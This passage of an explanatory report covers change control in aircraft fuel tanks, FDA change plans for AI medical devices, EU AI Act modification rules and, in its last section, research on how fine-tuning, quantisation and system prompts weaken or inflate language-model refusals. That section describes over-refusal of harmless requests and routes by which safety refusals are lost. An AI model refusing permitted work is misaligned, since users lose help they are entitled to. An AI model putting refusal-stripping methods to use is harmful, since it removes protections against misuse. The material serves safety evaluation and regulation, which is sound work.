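The lists have needed revision. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2017) proposed requiring operators of newer 737s to adopt the latest limitations because of "significant changes" to them. In 2020, after analysing the manufacturer's fuel system reviews, FAA ordered modifications to the fuel gauges of the same family. Aircraft evidently still needed design changes long after the 2001 deadline, although the original reviews may have identified the hazard, since regulators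 can take years to agree on a remedy.

A second type of protection reduces the harm if the list is incomplete. NTSB had named reliance on excluding ignition sources as a contributing factor in the loss of Flight 800. On average, centre tanks heated by air-conditioning equipment contained flammable vapour for up to 30 per cent of operating time, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for wing tanks. The 2001 rule required new designs to reduce flammable vapour or limit the damage from an explosion, and FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) added requirements for manufacturers and operators. One method feeds nitrogen into the tank to displace oxygen, so an overlooked ignition source is less likely to cause an explosion as long as the nitrogen system works. Boeing's 737 limitations now cover that system too.

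SFAR 88 was still in the FAA's regulations in July 2026. For new designs, 14 CFR 25.981(d) requires critical design configuration control limitations. These limitations cover features that prevent ignition sources and features that keep the tank from becoming flammable more often than the rule permits. Manufacturers must put the limitations in the Airworthiness Limitations section and visibly mark critical features wherever foreseeable maintenance, repairs or alterations could compromise them.

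## AI medical devices: approving changes in advance

An aircraft's fuel tank limitations list features that must not change. For medical devices that use AI, FDA can instead approve a list of changes that the manufacturer may make later. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, so a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission if it needs to change the device. This does not suit AI software, which developers expect to keep retraining and improving.

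In 2019, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the tests they must pass. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission.

### The three parts of a plan

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

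- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The guidance is not binding, but it covers devices on all the main routes to market, from those that resemble an existing product to those that need FDA's most demanding review.

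Any change outside the plan's description of modifications is subject to the ordinary rules. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of a different type of device, notes that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Leaving a change out of the plan therefore does not give the manufacturer more freedom, unlike leaving a setting off a drug company's list of established conditions.

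### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, a program made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and even experts agree only moderately when they interpret the scans. If the scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications. Under the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, doctors may use the program's output only as additional information within the wider diagnostic process.

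Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for IMVARIA, describe in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* how the company updated the program under its change plan. The first version used a neural network whose only input was the scan. The second combines this network with a vision transformer, a type of model that relates every region of an image to every other region. The transformer also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

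| Property | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help diagnose IPF before invasive tests | Unchanged |
| Inputs | CT scan | CT scan, age, sex and forced vital capacity |
| Model | Original network | Original network and vision transformer |
| If the extra patient data are missing | Not applicable | Uses version 1 |
| Training patients | More than 2,000 | Same group |
| Test patients | 300 from two US centres | Same 300 |
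| Required accuracy | Sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80% | Same, and neither figure more than 10 points below version 1 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with IPF whom the program identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom it classes as not having it. A missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm could lead a doctor to treat the wrong disease. The acceptance criteria protect patients from an update that makes either error much more common.

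The company described the transformer as a single pre-specified modification and did not retrain the program freely. The study does not show whether the plan would also let the company change the threshold, the score above which the program reports IPF. Lowering the threshold would identify more patients with IPF but also produce more false alarms, so the two accuracy criteria would limit how far the company could change it.

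Sources differ on when FDA approved the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that FDA authorised it with the original device, which reached the market in 2024. But FDA (2025) lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", which IMVARIA requested in June 2025 and received that November, and FDA confirms in the clearance letter that it reviewed the plan as part of that decision. The two accounts could both be correct if the later submission amended an earlier plan. The timing matters because a company can more easily meet its criteria if it saw the results before setting them.

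### What the acceptance criteria allowed

Of the 300 test patients, 83 had IPF and 217 did not. The first version identified 34 of the 83 (41.0 per cent), and the second identified 37 (44.6 per cent). Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent.

To meet the requirement for sensitivity above 30 per cent, the program must score well above 30 per cent in the test, because a slightly higher score could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were 30 per cent or lower. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it must identify at least 33 of the 83 patients, or about 40 per cent. Version 1 identified one more than that minimum. The equivalent minimum for specificity is 184 of the 217 patients, or about 85 per cent.

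The comparison with version 1 is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version could be worse by more than a set margin. The company set the margin at 10 percentage points before the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7. Both possible losses are well within the margin, so version 2 passed.

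The two versions gave the same answer for 96.7 per cent of the patients and different answers for the other ten. The published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The results are therefore better evidence that the update did no serious harm than that it helped.

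An update can also pass overall despite weaknesses in some groups of patients. Among the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the type the program is intended for, version 2's specificity was 84.5 per cent, but its confidence interval (76.0 to 90.4) extended below the required 80. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75 per cent of the predicted value, both versions identified only 11.8 per cent of those with IPF. A test of whether an update is worse than its predecessor does not detect this weakness, because both versions share it.

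The study sometimes says the new version will be compared with the originally authorised version, and sometimes with the previous one. For version 2 these are the same program, but by version 5 they would be different. If the company compared each version only with its predecessor, several small losses in accuracy could each pass and add up to a large one, much as separate changes can use up the margin in an aircraft's braking system. The fixed accuracy requirements would limit the total loss, but they become less reliable if the company keeps testing on the same 300 patients, because its developers gradually learn which designs do well on them.

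### When an update fails

Under the plan, an update must meet the accuracy requirements and pass the comparison before IMVARIA releases it. If it fails, doctors continue with the existing version, and the company can either rework the update and test it again or submit the changed device to FDA by the ordinary route.

Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model just misses the required standard and has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the company trains ten such models and tests each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, or at least require the company to record them all.

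Training the same kind of model twice can also give different results. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect invented answers. They trained each of 36 combinations of model and training data size 59 times, with different random starting conditions. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level and several did little better than guessing, which could not be seen from the average score.

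Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that lists the number of training runs, the number that failed, and an upper bound on the failure rate. If a developer makes 59 runs and all succeed, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent. A company that tests every model before release would catch most failed runs, so failures would mainly waste time. The failure rate matters more if a service automatically retrains a model for each hospital without checking every result. The experiment used text, so it does not show how often training fails for programs that read CT scans.

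### Which devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues analysed 794 AI devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4 per cent) had an authorised plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Dabek's team checked each plan for four elements and found a list of modifications in 90 per cent, a modification protocol in 83 per cent, a plan for notifying users in 74 per cent and an impact assessment in 72 per cent. The team used FDA's databases, so some elements may be missing from the short public summaries but present in the plans themselves. FDA recommends that public documents state the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how the company will inform users, according to the article *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

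Of the plans that covered notification, 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, while 30 per cent provided for contacting users directly. A doctor who has used a program for a year may not reread its instructions, and so could miss an update.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity, but say the barriers are unidentified. One possible explanation is that many companies do not know their future changes in enough detail. Generative AI may make planning harder, because a single model can do many tasks and its outputs are hard to score. FDA published a discussion paper on these devices in 2026. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun their benchmark tests on modified devices, but does not settle what evidence is necessary if another AI model helped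 choose the modification.

### The same changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to certify it. Before selling such a device, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the device against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

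Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that also either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for a system that continues to learn after sale. In the technical documentation specified by Annex IV, the provider must describe the changes and their effect on performance, and explain how the system will stay compliant. Fibresolve does not learn while doctors use it, so this wording does not clearly cover it. But Article 3(23) also exempts planned updates, because its definition of "substantial modification" excludes them.

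The table applies both sets of rules to four possible changes to Fibresolve. Neither regulator has ruled on these EU cases, and the entries are inferences from the rules.

| Change | US plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vision transformer as planned, and pass every test | No new submission | Not substantial if the initial assessment covered it |
| Add the same transformer without having planned it | Ordinary rules apply; may need a submission | Substantial only if it affects compliance or purpose |
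| Add the transformer as planned, but fail the sensitivity test | Cannot release under the plan | Falls outside the planned performance, so the provider cannot rely on the exemption |
| Use the program to predict how long patients will live | New intended use, outside the plan | Substantial if unplanned, because the purpose changes |

The last example is realistic, since Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite research in which a version of the classifier predicted mortality. That version could be almost identical to the one that helps with diagnosis, but the existing test results would not show that it predicts survival well. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) likewise says that retraining a model to correct declining performance carries different risks from retraining it for a new task, even if the technique and the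 type of data are the same.

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices and other AI covered by EU product safety law. Until then, manufacturers follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires them to monitor devices after sale and keep technical documentation up to date.

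From August 2028, manufacturers will have to classify changes under both the EU AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, whose categories do not match. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". The regulation controls changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and oversight by notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify devices.

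The AI Act also does not specify how detailed the description of a predetermined change must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining on new hospital data", or specify the data, the retraining method and the acceptance criteria. Without those details, an assessor has nothing to check, and the exemption could cover almost any update.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the AI Act relies on judgements about whether a system stays the same over time. In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses a program to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month. The provider also adds new fairness rules and a different type of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers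 make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that the system is still the same one. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario would compare what the system is for, which standards it must meet, and how well it meets them. If all three are the same, it is the same system. The new fairness rules and explanations change the standards the hospital's program must meet, so under this test they make it a different system unless the provider planned for them.

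This test is better than comparing code, since a provider can rewrite a program without changing what it does. But the test is too strict if taken literally. The second version of Fibresolve would count as a different system because it performed slightly better than the first. The test therefore needs tolerances, which someone has to choose. Ferrario also combines the various standards into a single score, so better explanations could offset worse accuracy, which a patient with a missed diagnosis would not accept.

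To assess safety, a regulator can ask whether the evidence for the old version supports the claims about the new one, and may not need to settle whether the two versions are the same thing. The evidence may support some claims and not others. After the hospital's program is retrained, tests of how it protects patient data might still be valid, but its earlier accuracy results would not be.

A similar question arises when two hospitals use one program at the same time. Suppose one hospital measures every patient's forced vital capacity and the other never does. Both have installed version 2 of Fibresolve, but every patient at the second hospital gets a result from version 1. Ferrario finds that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether evidence from one copy applies to another.

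### Whether drift within limits counts as foreseen

Some systems change without a separate release. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks using other software, may store information from earlier tasks and act differently later. A provider could state in its documentation that the system will adapt but keep its error rate below 5 per cent. It is unclear whether every change within that limit would then count as foreseen.

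The argument for accepting the limit is that it specifies an outcome, so an AI provider could let its system adapt as long as tests show acceptable performance. Similarly, a drug company with an online analyser can vary how long it mixes its powder. Without an allowance like this, Article 43(4) would do little for systems that continue to learn.

The drug company measures the powder in every batch, but an AI provider may learn of an error months later, if at all. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. On that view, a stated limit is useful only if the provider can detect when the system exceeds it. An overall error rate can also stay within its limit while performance falls sharply for a small group of patients.

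Even permitted changes can cause trouble for users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) considers doctors who have learned when to trust a program and then find that it gives a different answer for the same patient. For example, no regulator would need to reassess Fibresolve because of the ten patients whose results changed, but their doctors might reasonably want to know why. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so the paper proposes thresholds for which changes to disclose, and to whom.

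A fixed program can also become less accurate when its mix of patients changes. Article 3(23) covers changes to the system, so a new mix of patients does not count as a modification. The provider has to detect the loss of accuracy through monitoring, since there is no update to assess.

### Choosing a technique to avoid reassessment

Providers have a financial reason to keep their changes below the threshold for reassessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. The paper examines "avoision", in which a company obeys the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. It gives the example of seed producers who, after the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the rules.

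A medical AI provider might do something similar by rewriting a program's instructions instead of retraining its model, if regulators treated only retraining as a serious change. It might also split a large update into several small ones, or describe its planned changes so broadly that they cover everything. The AI Act was still new, so Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of it and relied largely on examples from other laws.

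The wording of Article 3(23) offers some protection because it concerns a change's effects on compliance and purpose, so the choice of technique should make no difference. But the provider usually makes the first judgement about these effects, as Southern California Edison did for its steam generators. A provider that wants to avoid reassessment can look less closely for harmful effects. Acceptance criteria that apply to every change, whatever the technique, would make this harder.

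Designing an update to avoid reassessment may benefit patients. If a company keeps a model's inputs and purpose the same so that it can reuse existing evidence, patients may get a safer update sooner. But avoiding reassessment is harmful if the company chooses a technique because nobody will test its effects.

### Identifying a system by its configuration

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a way to remove this judgement. The provider records the system's configuration, which consists of the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. The configuration is then identified by a digest, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing any part of the configuration changes the code. Approval applies only to the configuration with that code, and deVadoss would treat any change to it as a substantial modification.

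Approval would also come with a confidence level and an expiry date. The provider claims that the system's failure rate is below a limit for a stated mix of tasks. In deVadoss's main example, the limit is 5 per cent and an auditor checks 400 tasks. The system passes if it fails no more than 11 of them, or 2.75 per cent. A system with a true failure rate of 5 per cent or more therefore has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The approval ends on the expiry date, or earlier if monitoring raises an alarm or the configuration no longer matches its code. A fallback, such as human staff, then takes over.

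This makes the approval more precise than a certificate without an end date, but every change now requires another test. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of approval to compare three ways of controlling mistaken approvals. In the simulation, 70 per cent of the systems were acceptable and failed 2 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent were unacceptable and failed exactly 5 per cent of the time.

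| Rule for repeated tests | Acceptable systems approved | Series with at least one mistaken approval |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk of error each time | 21% | 1% |
| Use the same test each time | 94% | 23% |
| Adjust the permitted risk according to earlier results | 92% | 34% |

Halving the permitted risk almost eliminates mistaken approvals, but the test soon becomes too hard. Eventually the system must complete all 400 tasks without a failure, and a system that fails 2 per cent of the time has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The adjusting rule makes at least one mistaken approval in a third of the series, but keeps the expected share of approvals that are mistaken low. A regulator would have to decide which of these errors matters more. All the results come from simulations, and deVadoss did not test a real AI system.

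The tests would be hard to supply for medical devices. Fibresolve's 300 test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and nearly 95 per cent of them had surgical tissue samples to support their diagnosis. Finding 400 new patients with equally reliable diagnoses for every update could take years. An auditor who wanted a separate guarantee for a small group would need even more cases, about 31,200 in total by deVadoss's calculations if the group makes up 1 per cent of them.

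Treating every configuration change as substantial therefore seems unworkable for devices like this. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would end the approval, as would switching to a new model. A provider that found a security flaw would have to either leave it in place or withdraw the device during the tests. The early fuel tank limitations, which cited a single edition of a repair manual, had the same fault. The rule would also cancel the AI Act's exemption for planned changes.

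Withdrawing a system also has drawbacks. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 per cent. Switching to the fallback reduced the average number of failures from about 220 to 41 per 2,000 tasks. It was still the worse choice if using the fallback for a task was more than about a fifth as bad as a failure. If Fibresolve were withdrawn, doctors would have to rely on the expert judgements and biopsies that it was meant to supplement.

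The digest is more useful as a record. An auditor could use it to identify which version produced a test result and to detect a change that the provider had not reported. The provider could then run the tests its plan requires for that change, or send the change for review if the plan does not cover it. Some providers would need help from their suppliers even to do this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that build on another firm's model can struggle to get technical information about it. Such a company cannot calculate a reliable digest if its supplier can change the model without notice.

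An expiry date would be valuable even without the digest. If a hospital buys a new CT scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients, Fibresolve's code and digest stay the same. A fixed retesting date would give the manufacturer a reason to check the program's accuracy even though nobody had changed it.

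## Refusal training: what survives fine-tuning and compression

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. The developer trains the model on examples of good replies or on people's preferences between replies. The safety function is to keep the model from giving substantial help with harmful requests. To be useful, the model must also rarely refuse harmless ones.

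Engineers can't test a model's refusals separately from the rest of the model, as they could test a relief valve, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine a model's output.

Companies change models in three ordinary ways after the original developer has tested them. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. They quantise it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Or they leave the weights unchanged and write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. All three changes can affect refusals, although none targets them.

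### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on general instructions with no harmful content. Later studies have looked at how much the effect varies and what causes it.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, on two public collections of questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and collection five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They sent each resulting model 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination. In the most variable case, the model fulfilled 73 per cent of the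 harmful requests after one training run and 82 per cent after another.

They also replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the Llama model's own answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on these answers reduced safety much less, and on one dataset the model was safer than the original after one pass through the data, though slightly less safe by the end. The loss of refusals therefore seems to come mainly from the new content or style of the answers, and much less from the training procedure.

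The topic of the fine-tuning data also affects refusal rates. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and averaged their refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points after each type of fine-tuning.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
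|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fine-tuning on maths did little harm to any of the models. Fine-tuning on code reduced Llama 3.2's refusal rate to 13.6 per cent but barely affected Qwen3's, so we can't infer what happened to a model's refusals just from knowing that a company fine-tuned it on code. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be chance, but the difference between 0.3 and 64.5 points is far larger than the nine-point spread between Fraser's runs.

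Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can greatly reduce refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open models on 5,000 pairs of messages from a booking-support service. The average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6 per cent to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful answers peaked after as few as 100 training examples.

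Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall benefit to safety. One medical family, UltraMedical, improved consistently, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe got worse. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* also found unpredictable changes across 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. A company therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has either damaged or preserved its model's refusals.

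### Preserving and restoring refusals

Developers can protect refusals during fine-tuning by limiting weight updates that would weaken them. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with legal data. The average refusal rate was 51.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.6 per cent in a protected version. Protection also raised the law exam score by 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Only the party that controls the fine-tuning can use this method.

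Other methods repair a model after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations, and its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. They then combined its weights, layer by layer, with those of a safety-trained reference model. This took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0 per cent without lowering the model's medical exam score. Applying a repair too strongly can damage the model. When they applied a cruder patch at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5 per cent and the exam score to 20.7 per cent.

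These results come from single runs by a company that licenses the software it tested. The protected legal model also refused more than the original's 80.3 per cent. It may have become safer or may now refuse too much, but the average cannot show which because it covers only harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) warns that a model which refuses indiscriminately would pass every safety measure in the paper's experiments. An acceptance criterion for refusals therefore needs a maximum refusal rate for harmless requests as well as a minimum for harmful ones.

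### Storing the weights at lower precision

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits for each weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the space. An 8-bit copy allows 256 values, so its rounding errors are much smaller.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In formats from 8 bits down to Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, according to an AI judge, though the study's wider safety checks rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies. In seven of the 11 copies made with two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the measured quality of the text stayed about the same or improved.

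A 4-bit copy can also refuse more than the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 adversarially worded requests, and its default 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused harmless requests written in a similar style more often, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different stress test, 4-bit quantization raised Qwen2.5 3B's rate of harmful replies from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

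Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have these effects. Random or shuffled errors as large as the real rounding errors shifted the two affected models by several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, the models' behaviour changed roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Q4_K_M copies of the same two models showed no shift, although another format with the same number of bits per weight did affect Qwen2.5.

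On this evidence, the choice between 16 and 8 bits doesn't seem to matter for safety in the small models tested. At 4 bits, the rounding method does matter, so specifying only "4-bit" is not enough.

The two studies' results differ for AWQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's copy refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's did not reproduce the shift seen in the default 4-bit copy. The studies used different requests, which may explain the difference, but neither study resolves it.

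### Changing the system prompt

Changing the system prompt can change how often a model refuses, even though its weights stay the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The prompts included instructions to prioritise direct answers and instructions to prioritise refusing unsafe requests.

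They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, called discriminability, from its general willingness to refuse. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, the two measures are:

- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower criterion means that the model refuses more readily.

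The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing. It was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion but had no significant effect on discriminability, which stayed near 2.4.

For a model with a discriminability of 2.36, switching from the average "answer" prompt to the average "refuse" prompt would raise refusals from about 73 to 81 per cent for unsafe requests and from about 4 to 7 per cent for safe ones. A company that measured only refusals of unsafe requests would see an improvement, although the model had become no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The results are firmer for the ten open models than for the three leading commercial ones, which answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used to calculate these measures.

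Some systems are much more sensitive to the prompt than others. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on five models, with 36 questions about biological research. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. In the main experiment, 99.8 per cent of strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. The researchers think this points to the service through which users reach the models more than to the models' own weights. If so, the stable refusal rates are evidence about a safeguard outside the model, such as a classifier, and only weak evidence about refusal training.

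### Why general benchmark scores miss lost refusals

Companies usually check that an adapted model still does its job. A general benchmark, such as a set of exam questions, contains few or no requests that the model should refuse, so a model could stop refusing such requests entirely and still get the same score.

The clinical model's refusal rate fell by 29.5 points, while its medical exam score fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. Kadadekar's most extreme case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points even though its score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8 points. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* likewise found that changes in safety did not follow general capability scores when researchers fine-tuned models on harmless data in nine languages.

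System prompts can have the same effect. *OffTopicEval* (2025) lengthened a system prompt in stages and found that accuracy on the assigned task barely changed, while refusals of off-topic requests varied widely. Those requests were not harmful, so the result shows only that task accuracy and refusal can change separately.

A company also cannot estimate refusals from a benchmark score. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two rose together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others.

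A general refusal test has a similar weakness in that it can miss risks specific to the model's job. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on requests that tested fair lending, the share of replies containing biased reasons, such as an applicant's sex or religion, rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 24 requests, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

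### How many requests a refusal test needs

Suppose a company's chat model refuses 320 of the 400 harmful requests in a test set, or 80 per cent. After fine-tuning, it refuses 300, or 75 per cent.

Because both versions received the same requests, the company can look at the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose the model now answers 40 requests that it used to refuse, and refuses 20 that it used to answer. If fine-tuning had no net effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. The fall in the refusal rate is probably real, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points.

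It would be better to choose the size of the test set in advance. Let d be the fall that the company wants to detect, and q the share of requests whose outcome changes in either direction. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall, the number of requests is approximately:

n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

The table assumes that 5 per cent of all requests change from an answer to a refusal, as in the example.

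| Fall in refusal rate | Share of outcomes that change (q) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 20% | 155 |
| 80% to 75% | 15% | 470 |
| 80% to 78% | 12% | 2,350 |

With 400 requests, the company would miss a true five-point fall about a quarter of the time. If it used different requests before and after the change, it would need about 1,090 for each version.

Checking a handful of individual answers is no substitute for measuring the overall refusal rate. In Kaya's stress test, switching to an 8-bit copy changed the outcome for 3 to 10 per cent of requests, depending on the model, but no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. A few lost refusals may be offset by new ones on other requests.

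A test that finds no significant fall in refusals may have been too small to detect one. To claim that refusals were unchanged, Kaya therefore required the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change to lie within a 5-point margin. In the stress test, the 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 met this requirement when an AI judge labelled the replies. When Kaya labelled a sample by hand, the intervals were too wide to confirm the result.

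The AI judge's labels can be wrong. The judge marked 21 per cent of Qwen2.5's replies as harmful, whereas the human labels gave an estimate of 38 per cent. Much of the gap came from replies that reached the length limit just as the model began to comply.

### What can be claimed for a model not yet trained

A larger test set gives a more precise result for one trained model, but it does not show how the next training run will turn out. Choi and colleagues, who proposed the recipe card, studied how results vary between training runs in models that detect invented answers. They did not measure refusals, but their method would work for any test with a pass mark.

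A recipe here means everything that determines the outcome of training except chance, including the original model, the data, the settings and the software. Of the 36 recipes tested, 27 had an average score above the pass mark, but in 15 of those 27, more than one run in ten failed.

To make a claim about future runs, a developer has to count failures. If a recipe failed one time in ten, 22 independent runs would all succeed only about 10 per cent of the time. A developer with 22 successes and no failures can therefore be 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 10 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 per cent, the developer needs 459 successes and no failures. Fraser and colleagues made five runs for each combination. If all five succeeded, a developer could be 90 per cent confident only that the failure rate is at most 37 per cent.

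Suppose the company in the example requires its model to refuse at least 75 per cent of the test requests. If it trains 22 models by one recipe and all of them pass, it can make the 90 per cent claim about the next model before training it. The recipe is a validity condition for that claim. In one of Choi's tests, a recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question-answering data, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data.

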